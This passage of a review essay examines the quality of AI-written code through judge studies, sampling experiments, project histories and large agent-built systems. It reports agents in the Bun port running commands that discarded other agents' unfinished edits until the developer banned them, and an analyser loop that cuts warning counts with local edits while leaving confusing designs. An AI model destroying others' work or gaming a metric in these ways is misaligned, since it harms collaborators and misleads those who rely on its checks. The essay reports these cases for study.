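Asking a judge how readable or maintainable some code is leaves more room for bias. In one study that Kadam reviews, language models' readability scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's ratings for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another, every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and they favoured longer explanations of code where developers preferred shorter ones. This length bias is a particular problem for maintainability because, in the experiment with 36 growing programs, the number of lines predicted the cost of the next change better than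 any other measure. A judge that rewards length might therefore favour code that is more expensive to change.

Kadam's own judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with a correction for length, did better. Kadam rated 440 pieces of code from 1 to 5, and the judge's agreement with his ratings was 0.74 on a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. A second engineer, who rated 383 of the same pieces, reached 0.63, so by this measure the judge agreed with Kadam about as well as the engineer did. The written rating scale, the length correction and the newer model may explain why the results are better than in the older studies. However, all the human raters were Kadam or his colleagues, and people at one company may share preferences that other programmers don't.

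Models can also judge correctness without running the code, which would help when a project has no working test environment. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained models to pick the only fully correct solution from lists of two to five. The problems came from programming contests, and test results determined which solution was correct. The best way to train these judges depended on their size. Reasoning step by step before answering helped small models little but was essential for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. Contest solutions are short and have clear specifications, so this work doesn't show how well such a judge would assess a change to a large repository.

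### The value of choosing from several attempts

Researchers have proposed many ways to make AI systems write better code, such as asking for quality, having the model criticise its own work, or giving it warnings from a static analyser. Kadam's review of such techniques covers 628 studies dated from July 2021 to October 2026. Of these, 335 targeted efficiency, 182 security and 130 maintainability. For nearly three in ten of the techniques that improved their target, researchers did not report whether the code still worked as often as before.

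Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models. A technique that calls the model four times has an advantage over a single attempt even if its method is useless, because it has more chances to produce a good result. He therefore compared such a technique with best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative that uses the same number of calls. Best-of-n sampling generates n separate solutions, discards any that fail the tests visible in the task, and picks the one with the fewest analyser warnings.

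The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 5.5. The first row uses one call and the others up to four:

| Method | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Judge's score (1 to 5) | Complexity per function | Passes HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4 | 4.30 | 7.68 | 96.4% |
| Request for quality, then best of four | 20.0 | 4.42 | 7.53 | 99.1% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 20.5 | 4.31 | 7.54 | 89.5% |
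| Separate AI reviewer | 17.8 | 4.47 | 7.01 | 95.8% |
| Analyser feedback loop | 7.8 | 4.53 | 7.75 | 90.2% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 7.26 | 98.1% |

The analyser loop did well mainly on the number of warnings, which it was designed to reduce. On one model it left about half as many warnings as best of four, and the differences were similar on the other three. But the judge rated the loop's code lower than the best-of-four code on all four models, complexity did not improve consistently, and human ratings of the two methods did not differ clearly.

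Fewer warnings can still be a sign of better code. Across the 440 rated pieces, Kadam gave lower ratings to code with more maintainability warnings, a strong correlation of −0.81. The count seems to indicate quality well until a system works directly to reduce it. An agent can remove a warning with a small local edit that leaves a confusing design in place. In one user study from the review, people rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed the CodeQL analyser.

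On the DeepSWE benchmark, the analyser loop lowered Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate from 75.2% to 66.2%. No other model's pass rate clearly fell there, and no technique clearly changed correctness on recent contest problems. The risk of breaking code therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

With a single call, asking for quality raised maintainability warnings on all four of Kadam's models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines, and barely changed complexity. On Orlanski and colleagues' growing programs, asking for quality had sharply lowered structural erosion. One possible reason for the difference is that Kadam's maintainability tasks were mostly short pieces of code with little structure to improve, while Orlanski's agents built whole programs.

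### One success among 66 techniques

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n sampling, only one was clearly better on its main measure, while 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. The one success may be luck, because 66 comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of a false win, should produce one or two false wins.

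Most of the techniques still beat a single attempt, but this result suggests that much of their reported benefit comes from using the model more often. For the 15 techniques aimed at maintainability, the comparison is also biased towards best-of-n, because the main measure was the Pylint score and Pylint's warnings helped to choose the best-of-n solution. The experiment with ten techniques is fairer on this point, because it includes measures that the selection did not use. On those measures, best-of-n matched or beat each technique based on prompting, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer or retrieved examples in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

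The security results depended on the check used. Of the 29 techniques aimed at security, 23 triggered fewer alarms than best-of-n in a pattern-based detector, but only six beat it on a benchmark that runs the code to test whether it is both functional and secure. Code can avoid suspicious patterns and still be open to attack, or be safe only because it no longer works. Tests that try to exploit a program are therefore stronger evidence of security than a count of warnings.

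Kadam's paper is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Language models screened the literature and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed their decisions. When a second person checked a sample, they disagreed with the recorded direction of an effect 21% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 helped select the studies, graded the code and was one of the models under test. However, a second judge from another company broadly agreed with its scores. Kadam also repeated every experiment three times, and the finding that simple sampling is hard to beat agrees with earlier studies of correctness.

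### Better models and cleaner code

Kadam's results for 13 current models support the view that better models reduce the maintainability problem without any special technique. On single attempts, models that solved more contest problems also produced fewer maintainability warnings (correlation −0.96) and received higher scores from the judge (0.90). These pass rates correlated only weakly with two measures of efficiency (0.15 and 0.22).

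The pattern also appeared in larger tasks. Models that passed more DeepSWE tasks had lower erosion on SlopCodeBench (correlation −0.97) and higher scores on FrontierCode (0.91). Part of the FrontierCode correlation is unavoidable, because its scores also depend on whether the code works. But among the leading models, FrontierCode's quality criteria lowered the score to only 1.3 to 7.6 points below the share of correct solutions. By that measure, these models lose most of their points on patches that fail a blocking criterion, and few on untidy patches that otherwise succeed.

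These correlations may exaggerate how closely quality follows capability. The 13 models range from small open ones to the strongest commercial systems, and a few very weak models can produce a high correlation even if the best ones hardly differ. The pattern is less orderly on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which compares mostly strong models, since some newer models have higher erosion than GPT-5.5. Kadam also measured maintainability on all solutions, including those that failed, so his results show that stronger models write cleaner code overall, but not how much quality varies among solutions that pass.

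## Code in use: project histories and large systems written by AI

Most of the experiments described so far lasted hours or days, and nobody depended on the programs they produced. Histories of real projects cover months of work on software that people use. But AI tools weren't randomly assigned to these projects, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the tools. There are also reports on single large systems that AI agents wrote or translated, mostly from the companies that built them.

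### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can edit many files and run commands. Projects that use it often keep instructions for the agent in a file called `.cursorrules`. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, dated each project's adoption of Cursor by the first appearance of this file. They found 806 GitHub projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, and collected monthly data on them until August 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors and 209 commits.

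Projects that adopt new tools may already be growing faster than others, so comparing each project before and after adoption could mislead. He and colleagues therefore selected 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language as the adopters and had been similarly active in the preceding months. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in these comparison projects from the change in the adopters. For example, if the adopters go from 100 warnings to 150 on average while similar projects go from 100 to 115, the adopters would probably have gained about 15 warnings without Cursor, so its estimated effect is 35 additional warnings.

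To apply this idea to projects that adopted Cursor in different months, He and colleagues fitted a model to the months in which projects had not adopted it. The model predicts what each adopter's later months would have looked like without Cursor, and

effect = average of (actual value − predicted value)

The prediction accounts for anything that stays the same within a project, such as its subject, and anything that affects all projects in the same month. The design assumes that, without adoption, adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

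| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. This gain in speed disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

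Warnings and complexity are project totals, so they rise as a project grows. In a second analysis, which tracked code size more closely, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The first analysis also adjusted for the number of lines, so the two give different estimates of how much of the increase is due to size. The evidence that Cursor made code more complex is stronger than the evidence that it made code more prone to warnings, but the effect on complexity may be much smaller than 41.6%.

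He and colleagues also tested whether worse code slowed the projects down later. Projects with more complexity or more warnings added fewer lines in the following month. But they estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings rise about fivefold, to cancel the speed that Cursor added. The actual increases were far smaller, so the researchers suggest that many developers also lost interest in the tool. The gain in speed remained in months when a project edited its Cursor instructions, which suggests that people were still using it.

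A `.cursorrules` file shows only that somebody in a project tried Cursor, and developers in the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Both problems would tend to hide an effect. Consistent with this, warnings and complexity increased more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote most of the code. However, the results describe the models of 2024 and 2025 and mostly small open-source projects.

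### Issues that AI commits leave behind

Some AI tools sign the commits they help write, for example with an email address or a "co-authored by" line. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used these signatures to collect 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Five assistants, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor, had written or co-written these commits.

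Liu and colleagues ran linters and a security scanner on each changed file before and after the commit. To separate the problems a commit caused from those already in the file, they counted an issue as introduced only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that catches every error and ignores it. Another 6.0% were likely bugs and 4.7% were security risks. The same commits removed 439,817 older smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. For likely bugs and security risks, they added more than they removed.

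These figures can't show whether AI tools write worse code than people, because the study has no comparison group of human commits. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often use AI without leaving a signature, so a group of unsigned commits would contain AI-written code too.

They then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project, and found that 22.7% were. This figure is probably too low. Two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand, and the accuracy figures they published imply the following counts:

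| | Still present, according to people | Gone, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Still present, according to the program | 39 | 6 |
| Gone, according to the program | 9 | 45 |

The program was wrong about 6 of the 45 issues it labelled as present and 9 of the 54 it labelled as gone. If it makes both errors equally often in the full dataset, the share of issues still present is

0.227 × 39/45 + 0.773 × 9/54 ≈ 0.33

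About a third of the issues may have survived, though a sample of 99 leaves a wide margin of error. Some of the others disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, not because anyone fixed them.

Older issues were no less likely to remain in the code. Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% were still present, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If maintainers were gradually fixing old issues, the second figure should be lower. Developers may fix an issue soon after it appears or not at all, but the older issues also came from different models and projects.

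Automatic checks can detect every issue in the study. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites, the AI agent Devin wrote a function that used the variable `cache` without defining it. The function failed when it reached that line, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix the mistake. A linter can report this kind of mistake within seconds. Such issues persist because projects don't run the checks or don't act on the results. Liu and colleagues did not try to measure poor architecture, which their tools can't detect.

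### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Three of its researchers had also worked on the Cursor study.

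By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among developers at the company whose AI use did not change in those months. This controls for lasting differences between developers and for company-wide events.

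Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted a tool, and most of the gain built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. It is therefore fairly clear that AI raised output, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

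The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the change was not statistically significant. Older code may be harder for AI tools to change, but the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages and libraries.

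Code review changed more than anything else:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. In effect, the company replaced much of its human review with model judges and, in some cases, automatic approval.

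If this had let many more serious faults through, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one should have risen. Instead it fell slightly, because reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Pull requests that fix bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests in general. The extra fixes might repair old faults that developers finally had time for or new ones that AI tools introduced, and the data can't distinguish the two. Developers also tend to revert changes that break something immediately. Nobody would revert a patch for adding a twentieth copy of the calendar's merging code, because the page would still work. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes don't measure maintainability.

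None of these three studies isolates the effect of automatic checks. Their data don't show which changes had passed a thorough test suite, so they can't be used to compare projects by how strictly they test. At the company, AI-written code and AI review increased while human review decreased. If quality held up, the reason could be better models, good tests, the AI reviewers or the remaining human ones. An experiment could separate the effect of tests from the others by requiring stronger tests in randomly chosen teams, then measuring the effort that later changes take in all teams.

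### A C compiler tested against another compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He reports that 16 AI agents wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

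Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Besides existing test suites, he had an unusually good oracle in GCC, a widely used C compiler. This mattered most when the agents began compiling Linux. Linux either started or didn't, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini solved this in four steps:

1. A program chose most of the files in Linux at random and compiled them with GCC.
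2. It compiled the remaining files with the new compiler.
3. If the resulting system worked, those remaining files were probably fine.
4. If it didn't, the program moved some of them over to GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the faulty ones.

Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both, and finding these pairs took a further search. The earlier studies of software failures also found that many faults occur only when two conditions coincide.

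Carlini made only a few of the design decisions, such as supporting several types of processor and using an internal form of the program that suits repeated optimisation. The agents worked out the details. Compilers also have a well-established structure, which Claude had presumably learned from existing ones. The agents still tended to write the same function more than once, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticise and improve the design.

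In an earlier attempt with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, the agents produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The tests were mostly small programs, and real projects combine language features in ways that the tests did not.

The finished compiler also has weaknesses that its tests don't reveal. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. On one type of processor, Linux needs startup code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version takes up more than 60, so GCC compiles this part instead. A test that only checked whether Linux starts would still pass.

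Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic testing of every commit, but new features and fixes continued to break existing code, and he could not remove several of the remaining limitations. This could be because the code had become hard to change or because the remaining problems were too difficult for the model, and Carlini's account does not separate the two. He describes the code as reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

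Liu and colleagues count 3,957 commits by Claude in the project's history. Together, they added nearly 500,000 lines, about five times the size of the finished compiler, so the agents probably replaced much of what they wrote, although some of those lines may be tests or documentation.

Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, later reviewed the code. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he was generally impressed and concluded that design becomes more important as AI takes over implementation.

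### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Its developers wrote most of it in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into the language Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun's company in December 2025.

Bun moved from Zig to Rust because testing had not been enough to prevent memory errors. In Zig, programmers release memory themselves, and releasing it too early or twice can crash the program. Bun's developers already ran their whole test suite on every commit with a tool that detects such errors, and they fed Bun random programs around the clock, but they still had to keep fixing these crashes. In the part of Rust called "safe", the compiler rejects code with these mistakes, so the translation replaced some testing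 with a guarantee that holds for any input.

The project had two strong oracles. The Zig version showed what each file should do, and Bun's test suite contains about a million assertions. The suite is written in TypeScript and runs Bun from the outside, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version.

The agents also had almost no architectural decisions to make. Sumner wanted the new code to look like a direct translation of the old, so that the team would still recognise it, and planned to make it more typical of Rust later. Before the work began, he and Claude wrote a guide to translating common patterns into Rust. The agents tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448.

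The compiler, the tests and review by other agents each caught different problems in the Rust rewrite of Bun. No part of the first complete translation compiled, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in around 12 hours. After that they worked through the failing tests. At least two other Claude agents also reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

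One of the faults that the reviewers found had compiled without an error. In simplified form, the faulty line and its repair were:

```rust
pipe.close(on_pipe_close);             // faulty
Box::leak(pipe).close(on_pipe_close);  // repaired
```

Here `pipe` is a connection to another program. Calling `close` makes an outside library close it a moment later, but Rust automatically releases the memory for `pipe` as soon as the surrounding block of code ends. The library then uses memory that Rust has already released, and releases it a second time. The fix stops Rust from releasing the memory. Rust's compiler can't check what a library in another language does with memory, so its memory-safety guarantee stops at the boundary between the two languages. Researchers found most of the bugs in formally verified systems at the same kind of boundary.

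Part of the early trouble came from many agents working in the same folder, not from the code. Some ran commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished edits. Sumner stopped the work and banned those commands.

Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has included the port since 17 June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's claim that the port is included. Use by many people tests software much more broadly than a test suite does, but Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features.

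Anthropic says its developers moved ten other code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, to new languages within a month.

### A browser that did not compile

On 14 January 2026 Cursor's developers described an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked for almost a week on a new web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that some agents planned the work and others carried it out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. The planning agents probably made most of the architectural decisions.

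Two days later, a developer who writes under the name embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 compiler errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The project had automatic checks, but recent changes had gone into the main code even though the checks were failing. The post also notes that Cursor never explicitly claimed the browser worked. Cursor had published a video of it and written that the agents were making "real progress", but had not provided a version that others could build.

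In Conffab's repost of his article (2026), Willison describes the browser displaying Google's home page mostly correctly, with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. This account and the earlier one can both be true if somebody repaired the code in between, or if an earlier version had worked. A browser that can display one page with visible mistakes is still far less finished than a compiler that can build Linux.

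### Whether the oracle made the difference

| | C compiler | Bun | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig, translated into Rust | More than a million lines |
| Oracle | Test suites and GCC | The test suite and the Zig version | A judge agent at the end of each cycle |
| Who set the architecture | Carlini in outline, then the agents | The developers of the Zig version | Probably the planning agents |
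| What the checks caught | Wrong output and broken features | Compiler errors, failing tests and memory faults | Compiler errors, which did not stop later changes |
| Result | Builds Linux but is hard to extend | In use inside Claude Code | Displayed a page with visible mistakes |

These cases suggest that tests can be enough to check a whole system when a reference implementation or a mature test suite already exists. This fits the earlier point that an old version of a program can serve as the oracle for a new one. But three cases are too few to establish the pattern, and the comparison has several problems.

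The browser's developers could have had good oracles too. Willison calls the public test suites for web standards "the cheat code" for building a browser, and agents could also have compared its pages with those of existing browsers. The clearest difference between the projects is how strictly people enforced the checks, since an oracle is of little use if failing it has no consequences. Carlini blocked commits that broke existing features, and Sumner's agents worked until the tests passed. In the browser project, changes were merged even while the compiler was reporting errors.

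The projects with strong oracles also had the clearest designs to follow. Bun's agents copied an existing architecture almost file by file, and the compiler's agents followed a familiar one. Either project might have succeeded because of its oracle, its design, or both. The projects also used different models, and Sumner's did not exist when Cursor ran its experiment.

A better test would vary one thing at a time. Researchers could ask agents to translate the same program with and without access to its test suite, or give agents a strong test suite but no existing design. A product that nobody has built before would be harder still, because its developers would have neither a reference program nor a complete specification.

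Carlini and Sumner work for the company that sells the model they used, and Cursor sells the kind of agent it was demonstrating, so they all have a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders can still partly check their main claims because Carlini published the compiler's code and Cursor published the browser's, which allowed outsiders to find the browser's faults within two days. A company whose agents fail on a large project has little incentive to publish anything, so the known cases probably overstate how often such projects succeed. Carlini does mention the earlier compiler that passed its tests but could not build a real project, but only as background to the later one that could.
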